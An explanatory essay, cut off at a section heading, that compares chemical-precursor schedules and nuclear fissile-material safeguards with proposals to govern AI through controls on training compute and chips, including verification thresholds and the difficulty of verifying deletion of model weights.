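# Controlling Inputs Instead of Capabilities: Chemical Precursors, Fissile Material and AI Compute

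## What an input control is, and why AI raises the question

An input control regulates a material or machine needed to make something dangerous, rather than the dangerous thing itself. Two arms control regimes depend on such controls. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governments report on certain industrial chemicals and admit inspectors to the plants that handle them. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, most of the world's governments let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their stocks of uranium and plutonium. In the 2020s researchers began to propose similar controls on the specialised computer chips used for artificial intelligence.

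### Use, possession and inputs

Chemical weapons have come under three kinds of rule in the past century, which makes them a convenient example for telling the kinds apart.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war between its signatories (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*). Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the Protocol belongs to the laws of war and so put no limit on acquiring or stockpiling the weapons, though he argues that it discredited them and so prepared the ground for their abolition decades later. By April 2025, 146 states had joined. The weakness of such a rule is that a breach comes to light only when somebody uses the weapon.

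A possession ban forbids holding a weapon or capability, whether or not anyone uses it. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) commits each member never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons", or transfer them to anyone. Members must also destroy the weapons they already have and the plants that made them. By July 2023, they had destroyed, under international verification, all of the roughly 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared.

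Article VI of the same Convention contains an input control. Each member must declare certain chemicals and facilities every year and let inspectors in. The article also gives every member the right to make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes such as industry, farming and medicine. Members need this right because some of the chemicals on the Convention's lists are also used in inks, toiletries and detergents. The rule therefore leaves most of the trade alone but requires governments to account for it. If it works, it can reveal a weapons programme that is still buying supplies.

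### Precursors, fissile material and compute

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a precursor as any reactant used at any stage of producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method. A toxic chemical is one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. These definitions cover too many chemicals to inspect, so the Convention has three schedules, which list the toxic chemicals and precursors that members must declare and open to checks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, has 193 member states. Its technical staff carry out the inspections, while each government polices its own industry and files the declarations.

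Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains this reaction, so enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA's safeguards glossary classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as "direct use" material, which can go into an explosive device without further enrichment. Nearly all plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces and is produced in reactors, is also direct use material. Uranium below 20%, which fuels most power stations, is "indirect use" material. The IAEA tracks both kinds through safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and visited more than 1,300 sites. For 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation,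 resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), it reported nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, along with some 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals that its staff checked.

Compute is processing power. The AI models behind chatbots and software agents consist mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training finds those numbers. A program runs data through the model, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, without changing its weights, to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, counted in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers), and run mostly on specialised chips.

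Regulators are interested in training compute because AI systems trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) report in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million over the previous thirteen years, and that in many areas a model's score on its training task improves predictably as compute rises. They also point out that chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone much more easily than it can data, algorithms or finished models. Governments already regulate compute piecemeal, through export controls on advanced chips and legal duties that apply above a set amount of training compute, but no international agency oversees chips as the OPCW oversees chemicals and the IAEA oversees uranium.

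### What stands behind the control

Both treaties forbid the weapon itself and regulate inputs to check that members obey. Anyone borrowing from them for AI has to start with this fact.

Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), amounts to a possession ban for states without nuclear weapons, though it never uses the word "possess". These states undertake not to receive, manufacture or "otherwise acquire" the weapons, which leaves them no lawful way to come to hold one. The ban exempts any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those five promise not to hand weapons to others or help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

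Article III then adds safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of what the non-nuclear states have promised. The safeguards are meant to prevent diversion, which means moving a controlled input from its declared use or place to a forbidden one. Under Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members similarly submit scheduled chemicals to inspection so that others can check whether they are meeting their obligations.

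The IAEA glossary gives three objectives for safeguards in a state whose whole nuclear programme is covered: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Finding warheads is not one of them. The agency can leave warheads out because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which must come either from a declared stock, leaving it short, or from a plant that the government never declared. Accounting for the material can therefore give inspectors evidence about a weapon without their having to find it.

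The possession ban also applies to weapons that the input control misses. A bomb in a non-nuclear-weapon state would breach the NPT even if the state's uranium accounts balanced exactly. Under a provision known as the general purpose criterion, a chemical that appears on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone holds it to poison people.

The most far-reaching AI proposals would control inputs without also banning possession of the end product. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a regime based on an international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025. States would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute (a compute threshold), move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let rival states verify all of this. Anyone could still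 run existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. The regime as he describes it has no rule against possessing a model, since it aims to stop dangerous ones from ever being made.

Even Barnett's plan does not rely on the compute control alone, because it would also restrict research that makes training cheaper or easier to spread across small sites. But it depends almost entirely on that control. A developer who used better methods to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold would break no rule on training, and there would be no rule on possessing the model. Heim and colleagues ask for much less. They treat compute as one tool among several, best suited to risks from a small number of very large models, and warn that it works badly against small specialised ones. A government that followed their advice would lose less if the control failed,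 because it would also have other laws.

### Why a ban on holding a model is hard to verify

The natural fix is to forbid anyone to hold a model that can do certain terrible things. Such a rule would be difficult to draft, since somebody would have to define those things and test for them, but chemists and lawyers managed something comparable with "toxic chemical". Verifying compliance would be harder because of the nature of model weights.

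A model's weights are stored as a file, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte for the largest open models, those whose developers publish the weights. A file of that size fits on a portable drive. The figure is less certain for closed models because companies generally do not disclose their size. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original intact, so it does not create a shortfall in anyone's stock.

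Even without theft or cheating, ordinary training produces many copies of a model's weights. A large run keeps copies on different hardware at once and saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, so many machines hold copies by the end of training.

If a government then agrees to delete such a model and invites its rivals to watch, the inspectors can see technicians wipe every drive in the building, but they can't rule out copies stored elsewhere. Barnett considers adding a tamper-proof log of the whole training process, but finds that this would not be enough, because someone with physical access to the chips might still extract the weights without leaving an entry. The developer, which is the party under inspection, is better placed to do this than any outsider. Surveillance that begins on the day of the agreement is also insufficient, because a copy may have been made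 earlier. He concludes that verifiably deleting weights is an unsolved problem. This affects honest governments too, since they can delete every copy they have and still be unable to convince anyone.

Model weights are even harder to control once they are published. If a developer shares weights with a limited group, the authorities might step in before the weights spread further, though Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the authorities no longer have a single holder to inspect.

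Keeping accounts of the input helps nuclear inspectors a great deal because each additional bomb needs its own load of fissile material. It gives little help in tracking copies of a trained AI model, because copying one takes almost no compute. Perfect records of every chip in the world could show that somebody had carried out a training run of a certain size, but not whether the resulting model now exists in one place or in fifty.

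A ban on possession can still be useful. Arms control has never offered strict proof of compliance. According to the IAEA's glossary, absolute assurance is impossible, so the agency aims for credible assurance instead. Governments thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 was worth having even though it has no verification system. A ban on holding certain models could likewise let governments punish the violators they catch. Barnett also wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development, and his argument for acting before training depends on deletion being hopeless. The problem is unsolved as of 2026, but someone may yet solve it. Inspectors could also watch for use, since a model does nothing until somebody runs it, although running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

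Barnett expects states to accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their competitors are doing the same. If he is right, the United States and China would not abide for long by a possession ban that nobody can check. The control on compute would then have to both restrain states and assure them that their rivals are complying, whereas the two treaties divide these functions between a ban and its inspectors. The chemical and nuclear record can help show whether an input control can do both, and under what conditions.

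## Choosing an input that can be controlled

A nuclear weapon needs steel, wiring and electricity as well as fissile material, but a treaty that rationed steel would inconvenience everyone without stopping anyone from building a weapon. An input control has to target an ingredient whose restriction would hinder the people it is meant to stop. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress, suggests as a rule of thumb that controls be placed on steps that a government finds slow or difficult without outside help, rather than on steps that rely on common equipment and know-how.

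A fuller version has six tests:

- Nobody can make the dangerous thing without the input.
- Inspectors can detect it and, ideally, tell lawful use from unlawful use.
- They can count it, in a unit that bears some relation to the danger.
- Its holder can keep it from other people.
- Few suppliers make it, so that agreements with a few governments or companies cover most of the market.
- Innocent users can live with the rules.

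Four of these tests come from recent work on AI chips. The first and last come from American consultants who were trying in 1946 to decide whether and how atomic bombs could be controlled. No treaty contains the list. The first test matters most, because being able to count an input easily doesn't help if people can make the dangerous thing without it.

### How the nuclear case reached uranium

In June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the US government a memorandum now known as *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Historians remember it for its plea not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but the scientists also worked out what governments could and could not control.

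The scientists first ruled out secrecy, because the basic facts of nuclear power were already known abroad and they expected Soviet physicists to retrace the American work within a few years whatever Washington concealed. They also ruled out cornering the supply of uranium ore. Western powers held the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, and the scientists thought the chance that it had no large reserves was too small to rely on.

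Some American officials were more hopeful. A 1945 government paper on uranium supplies, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, rated Soviet ore as far inferior to the Allies' and probably out of reach unless Moscow disregarded the cost. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A supply may be concentrated only because of what people have found and built so far, so the Chicago scientists were right not to base a policy on that concentration.

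That left an agreement between governments, which Franck and colleagues thought could work at either of two levels. The simpler one was to ration the ore. Agents of an international board would live at the mines, and each country would receive too little uranium to produce fissile material on a large scale. This would also prevent anyone from developing nuclear power. The other level required more trust. Countries could produce as much as they liked, but the board would keep exact records of every pound of uranium mined. Although these records would reveal theft, Franck and colleagues saw that a country could lawfully stockpile pure fissile material, then leave the agreement and quickly convert it into bombs.

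The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, later credited the scientists with identifying nuclear materials as the critical "choke point", where a control can block everything that comes after it.

Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee that took up the problem the following winter. Its board of consultants, under David Lilienthal, included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, completed in March 1946, contains the classic argument that uranium passes the first test. If people could soon get atomic energy from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, protecting against its misuse would be vastly harder. But only the very lightest and very heaviest atomic nuclei release energy on a large scale. The light ones do so in conditions like those inside the sun, which nobody then knew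 how to reproduce. Among the heavy ones, uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. The consultants also proposed controlling thorium, because someone who already had a fair amount of uranium could use it.

They wanted only arrangements with a reasonable prospect of lasting "for the next decade or two", and they expected to add other materials if science required it. The United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, which disproved their doubts about light nuclei. Their conclusion still held, because a hydrogen device needs a fission explosion to set it off, and so needs fissile material.

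Uranium was also easier to control because rich deposits form only in special conditions, which would limit the area an agency had to survey. It had few commercial uses in 1946, so few people would object to controls.

The consultants had begun by looking for an inspection system, but concluded that inspectors could not be the main safeguard while governments ran their own nuclear industries. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that any mine outside the Authority would then be a breach simply because it existed. Inspectors would not have to find out what its owners intended. If governments mined uranium themselves and promised to use it peacefully, inspectors would have the much harder task of detecting the misuse of a lawful mine.

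*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also considered innocent users. A total monopoly would "be hard to live under", and the scheme might lose support as a result, so the report separated dangerous activities from safe ones. It classed mining, enriching uranium and producing plutonium as dangerous. It classed medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers as safe, along with small research reactors and, with some supervision, power reactors that ran on treated fuel. If atomic power grew, the report expected about half of it to be open to private companies and national governments. It warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to keep redrawing it would not deserve confidence.

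Governments never set up the Authority. The United States presented a version to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports one interpretation, that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The later system of safeguards is much closer to the Chicago scientists' second scheme, in which governments run their own plants and inspectors check the records. The consultants had called the prospects of any such arrangement hopeless. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, a poor result by the standard of 1946 but not a hopeless one.

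The point of control has also moved from uranium ore toward fissile material and the plants that produce it. OTA noted that by 1993 ore was widely available, but obtaining weapon-usable material was still the greatest single obstacle for most countries seeking nuclear weapons.

### Why knowledge made a poor chokepoint

Governments could have tried to control designs instead of materials, and the United States did keep its designs secret. Acheson's committee had to estimate the value of such secrets because its own plan would have disclosed some of them. In the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the committee judged that disclosure might save a country up to one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb.

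In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California tested the value of secrecy more directly with the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and nobody knew how far a new entrant could get without classified help. According to declassified records, the laboratory asked two young physicists with recent doctorates in 1964 to design a weapon using only published literature, and a third joined in 1965 (National Security Archive, 2025). The managers required them to communicate with the supervising committee in writing so that its members' reactions would not give them hints. After about three years, the physicists had produced a design that Livermore's experts judged workable.

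The result is strong evidence that classification could not be the main barrier. It is weaker evidence that any government could easily do the same. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's account, told officials that three physicists chosen at random would probably have failed, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. He also thought that practical skill is hard to pass on and that blueprints convey only part of it. The physicists also designed a bomb without building one, and the historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that a paper design is trivial compared with producing the fissile material and assembling a device. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier, though its staff think design information deserves protection too.

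### Why chemicals are harder

Chemical weapons are different poisons made from different starting materials, so no single chemical is as central to them as uranium is to nuclear weapons. Negotiators therefore had to deal with many inputs at once, and a great many of these already had legitimate uses.

In the 1970s a US–Soviet working group took up the need to control precursors, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's National Authority CWC, the government office that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1993, just after governments had finished negotiating the Convention, OTA explained why control would be hard. There were hundreds of times more civilian chemical plants than nuclear facilities, and companies made medicines, pesticides and other ordinary products from many of the same chemicals that go into weapons, in much the same equipment. An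 unsafeguarded nuclear plant in a country that has renounced nuclear weapons would probably indicate an illegal programme, because such a country has almost no lawful reason to have one. A chemical plant that could make a poison might have only a civilian purpose, so OTA wrote that "Intent cannot be inferred directly from capability."

The 1946 consultants hoped to avoid this problem by making the operation itself illegal. Chemical negotiators could not do the same, since no government would hand its chemical industry to an international authority or close most of it down. They had to write rules that let innocent trade continue. Commercial usefulness became one of the grounds for placing a chemical on a particular list, along with toxicity and past use in war, according to India's National Authority CWC's *Fundamental Provisions*. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that companies make in large quantities,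 mainly for sale, according to FindLaw's guide for American industry, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Chlorine is on no schedule because its uses are so widespread, although OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes that people have used it as a weapon in recent years.

Chemical precursors are a middling target for control at best. They are easy to weigh, and a few have little civilian use, but the precursors an inspector finds usually belong to a lawful business.

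### What makes compute a candidate

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) rated each on four properties that make an input governable. Compute was the only input to rate high on any of them, and it rated high on all four.

Detectability is the most obvious of the four. Training and running leading models takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that need heavy cooling and a lot of power. One cluster of 20,000 chips that Amazon's cloud division had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. In 2023 the world had only around 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts. Algorithms and data leave no such trace. But most large data centres run ordinary computing, so finding one does not show that it is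 used for AI. An operator could also conceal a site at some extra cost.

Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. A developer must either own chips or rent time on someone else's, and whoever has the hardware can disconnect a user. Two people cannot use the same processing power at the same moment. Data and algorithms are excludable only while they stay secret. Once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

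An input is quantifiable if an inspector can count or measure it. Chips come in whole units, and each has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. Skilled people are the hardest input to measure, because nobody has a reliable way to compare researchers and a free society limits how closely they may be tracked.

The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips that manufacturers produced for outside customers. To print very fine circuits, it depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. These shares date from 2020 to early 2024, and Sastry and colleagues warned that they could change. New suppliers struggle to enter the market. ASML's machines, for example, took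 decades and billions of dollars to develop.

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, though the reasons for them are mostly sound. The finished model also gets low ratings for detectability and quantifiability, a medium rating for excludability and a high rating for concentration, since few organisations can train a leading model.

The four properties don't cover the first test, whether anyone can do without the input. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that developers can't do without compute, citing the steep growth in training compute and the gains it brought. This evidence differs in kind from what the consultants had in 1946, when they could rely on the physics of what a chain reaction requires. No law of nature fixes how much compute a model needs to reach a given ability, and better methods keep lowering the amount. A developer needs huge amounts of compute to stay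 in the lead, but someone who only wants to match last year's models may need much less.

A control on data-centre AI chips would leave most chip users alone but could still affect many people who use AI for ordinary purposes. Sastry and colleagues estimated that these chips made up less than 1% of all advanced chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 chips of every kind, so a rule on them would not touch phones, cars or office computers. To spare ordinary users, they recommend keeping small-scale computing outside any control. But the controlled chips do mostly ordinary work. Google attributed 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021 to inference, and Amazon's cloud division estimated inference at 90% of its workload. A hospital or bank that uses an AI service depends on the same kind of hardware as a dangerous training run. Sastry and colleagues also expect the line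 between AI chips and consumer chips to blur, because in principle somebody could link many gaming processors together and train on those.

### Where chips and uranium part ways

Sastry and colleagues compare uranium with chips. Miners dig up uranium ore, others process it, and enrichment plants turn it into fuel or weapon material. Manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of varying ability. Both sequences are slow, expensive and open to monitoring at several stages, and both have numerical measures of quality. Chips may be even easier to control because their supply is more concentrated. Between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, while some steps in chip production have only one supplier.

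The comparison needs an adjustment, as the paper acknowledges. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, rather than to the uranium itself, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Fissile material that goes into a bomb is missing from the stock, but a chip used in a forbidden training run is still in its rack afterwards, so an inventory would not reveal the run. Inspectors would need to account for what the chips did as well as where they are.

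Two other differences make compute harder to control than nuclear material. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material, and many of the methods nuclear inspectors use to check declarations have no equivalent for chips.

The other difference is that publishing a model's weights defeats a control on training compute for that model, while publishing a weapon design leaves the control on fissile material in place. In the Nth Country Experiment, three physicists produced a credible bomb design but were still far from having a bomb. Someone who downloads a trained model's weights already has the finished product. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments would have to put controls in place before dangerous weights spread. Nuclear governance, by contrast, mostly developed in response to crises.

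One idea from 1946 does carry over. Under Barnett's proposal to gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, any large cluster elsewhere would be a breach, whatever its owner was computing. Inspectors would need to judge motive only inside the monitored sites.

### Does AI have an excludable input at all?

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. It grants that compute comes closest, but cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export rules, and predicts that Chinese companies will catch up with the firms that now dominate the supply chain. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them.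 It adds that companies have a commercial reason to spread their models widely.

"Excludable" has two meanings in this argument. In the ordinary economic sense, a chip is excludable because its owner can keep others from using it. The critics have shown that a group of governments has trouble keeping every chip from a large and determined country. Nuclear controls leak as well, and North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal networks. A leak of chips may do less damage than a leak of fissile material, because a small amount of stolen plutonium can be a large share of what a first bomb needs, while the largest training runs take tens of thousands of chips. This difference matters less if the smuggling is as large as the reports suggest, or if developers learn to manage with fewer chips.

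The critics have a stronger case that compute controls won't last. The dominance of a few chip companies resembles the Western hold on uranium ore in 1945, which some officials mistook for a lasting advantage. Sastry and colleagues agree that progress in hardware and software will erode many compute controls, and suggest that the controls may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it. The critics in AI Frontiers similarly describe export controls as a way to gain time, but the two camps disagree about how valuable that time is. A temporary chokepoint is worth having if governments use the time to build defences or agree on something more durable, and the 1946 consultants asked for only a decade or two.

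Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept more of the analogy, agreeing that both technologies need finite physical inputs and that a regime could use chips to control who builds the most advanced models. They object instead that AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear programmes, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help terrorists find poisons. They also think that little can stop a model from spreading after its release, and would prefer governments to agree on rules of behaviour.

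Separating plutonium from spent fuel can serve a peaceful purpose, although it is sometimes described as having none. In 1993, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment, the world had a surplus of some 70 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium under safeguards, and European and Japanese plans to reuse plutonium as reactor fuel were adding to it. Still, inspectors can get a fair idea of what a uranium stock's owner can do with it from its enrichment level. The number of FLOP in a training run indicates that the model is large, which is only loosely connected with whether it is dangerous and has nothing to do with its owner's intentions.

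Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, defends the comparison against such objections. She argues that it gives researchers useful concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ, and that they learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good argument for studying the nuclear case but a weaker one for copying a specific control, because a control on chips will work only if chips have the properties that made the control on fissile material work.

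The table scores the three inputs on that basis. Several scores are debatable, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Test | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do without it | High: physics allows no nuclear weapon without it | Low: the weapons are many different poisons, with no common ingredient | Medium: the most advanced models need vast amounts, but better methods reduce the need |
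| Inspectors can detect it | High: it is radioactive, and an undeclared plant is itself suspicious | Low: weapons work can look like ordinary manufacturing | Medium: large data centres are conspicuous, but their computations are not |
| Inspectors can count it | High: weight and enrichment level both bear on the danger | Medium: weighing is easy, but the amount says little about purpose | Medium: chips are easy to count, but counting them does not reveal how owners use them |
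| Holders can withhold it | High: owners guard it closely, and few people have any claim to it | Low: ordinary trade depends on selling many of these chemicals | Medium: owners can cut off users, but smugglers move chips and published weights bypass training |
| Few suppliers make it | Medium: many countries have ore, but few plants make weapon-usable material | Low: chemical companies operate all over the world | High in 2024: one company led manufacturing and another made its key machines |
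| Innocent users can cope | High: most civilian users need only low-enriched fuel or small quantities | Medium: industry can live with reporting, but not with a general ban | Medium: few chips fall under the rules, but those chips run everyday services |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake because the tests are not equally important. Precursors' low score on the first test matters less under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a poison made from an unlisted chemical is still illegal. A low score on that test would matter much more for a compute control that is not backed by a possession ban, and compute's score on it is the most likely to fall as methods improve.

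## Drawing up the list and setting the thresholds

Once negotiators have chosen an input to control, they have to decide how much of it triggers the rules and what the rules then require. With no minimum amount, a rule on toxic chemicals would apply to a bottle of bleach, and a rule on AI chips would apply to a single graphics card. Most thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention only oblige a company to file a declaration or admit inspectors. The IAEA's best-known figures, its significant quantities, guide the agency's own planning and place no obligations on the material's owner. The compute thresholds that governments have put into law so far impose duties to report, test and publish. A draft agreement from November 2025 would ban training runs above its limit.

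### How chemicals get onto a schedule

Governments assign chemicals to three schedules by weighing criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have been developed, stockpiled or used as weapons, their close chemical relatives, and precursors one production stage away from them. Having little or no peaceful use is another reason to put a chemical there. Schedule 2 is for other poisons that could serve as weapons, and for precursors that are important in making the worst ones, especially if industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have a history as weapons or are used to make them, but that industry may produce on a large scale. Governments only have to take these criteria into account, so no single one is decisive.

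Armies have used phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons, yet both are on Schedule 3, which has the lightest rules. According to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, manufacturers use these chemicals to make polycarbonate resins, polyurethane plastics and some farm chemicals. Saxitoxin, a natural shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1, although laboratories need tiny amounts of it as a reference sample to test shellfish for contamination.

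Some entries in the annex name a whole family of related compounds, and every possible compound in the family counts as listed unless explicitly excepted. By the end of 2023 governments had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Listing by family means that a small change to a molecule usually leaves it on the list, though governments still had to extend Schedule 1 in 2019 to cover nerve agents the original entries had missed.

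### From 100 grams to 200 tonnes

Schedule 1 is the only schedule with a general ban. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing alarms and protective equipment, and may not have more than one tonne of them in total. Industrial and agricultural uses, which are legitimate reasons to hold other toxic chemicals, are not permitted. Most production must take place at a single small facility in each country, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. The state may approve other sites to make up to 10 kg a year each. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine needs no declaration.

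Even with an exemption like that, a strict rule can affect people it was not meant for. Governments must generally notify the OPCW 30 days before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. In 1999 they relaxed this rule for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, which now need notice only by the time of transfer.

The other schedules allow companies to make and use the chemicals but impose duties on those handling larger amounts. The table gives the annual figures from OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the agency's edition of the treaty and its annexes.

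| Chemicals | A site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine outside the main facility | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, part A, chemicals marked for special limits | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |
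| Unscheduled organic chemicals of all kinds | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |

The largest of these figures is two million times the smallest. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration level is one tenth of the level at which inspectors may come (UK government, 2025), so the OPCW learns about a plant well before it is big enough to be inspected.

The thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 also cover different activities. A Schedule 2 site counts what it produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three years, and what it expects to handle in the next. Processing means physical work such as blending, and consuming means turning the chemical into something else. For Schedule 3 only production counts, so a paint company that buys one of these chemicals as a raw material does not have to declare its plant. Covering every user of phosgene would have meant inspecting much of the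 plastics industry.

The last two rows concern chemicals that are on no schedule. The Convention calls them "discrete organic chemicals", roughly any identifiable compound of carbon. They are mostly harmless, but companies must declare them because a factory that makes hundreds of tonnes of ordinary compounds has equipment and staff that might be able to make something worse. Inspectors visit chiefly to confirm that the factory isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. The lower limit applies to compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because many known chemical weapons contain one of these elements. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt, and the rest report their output in broad ranges. Companies have declared thousands of sites in this class. Of the Convention's rules, this one most resembles a proposal to register every large data centre, whatever its owner computes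 there.

### Thiodiglycol and the general purpose criterion

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in water-based inks, dyes and some resins, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. It is in part B of Schedule 2, so the one-tonne and ten-tonne thresholds apply.

An ink maker that blends 600 kg of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, at one site each year is under the one-tonne threshold and declares nothing. If its use grows to four tonnes, the company has to report each year, through its government, how much it used, how much it expects to use next year and what kinds of product the chemical went into. At twelve tonnes, the OPCW may send inspectors to check that the plant's work matches the declaration. These rules don't normally affect printers who buy the finished ink, because a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical generally needs no declaration unless the chemical is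 easy enough to recover, and the total amount large enough, to pose a risk.

Whether the thiodiglycol is legal depends on the general purpose criterion in Article II of the Convention, not on any of these figures. The criterion treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, except those intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

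If somebody keeps five kilograms of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas, those five kilograms are a chemical weapon, even though a site does not have to declare the chemical until it handles a tonne. The ink maker's twelve tonnes are lawful. If inspectors found the same company holding 300 tonnes with no orders to explain them, the managers' assurance that it was all for ink would not be enough, because the quantity has to fit the purpose too. This requirement matters a great deal in practice because inspectors can compare a stock with an order book even when they cannot tell what a manager intends.

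The criterion covers unlisted chemicals such as chlorine in the same way. According to the OPCW annex, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Convention's definition of a toxic chemical also applies regardless of the chemical's origin or method of production. A new poison made to kill people is therefore illegal from the start, without any amendment.

But the criterion does not require anyone to declare their chemicals. A person holding five kilograms of thiodiglycol files no declaration, so someone has to suspect the holder before the rule can be applied. A government that relied on the criterion alone would have an excellent definition of a violation but no regular way to find violators. Inspectors therefore use the schedules to decide where to look routinely.

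### How much plutonium counts

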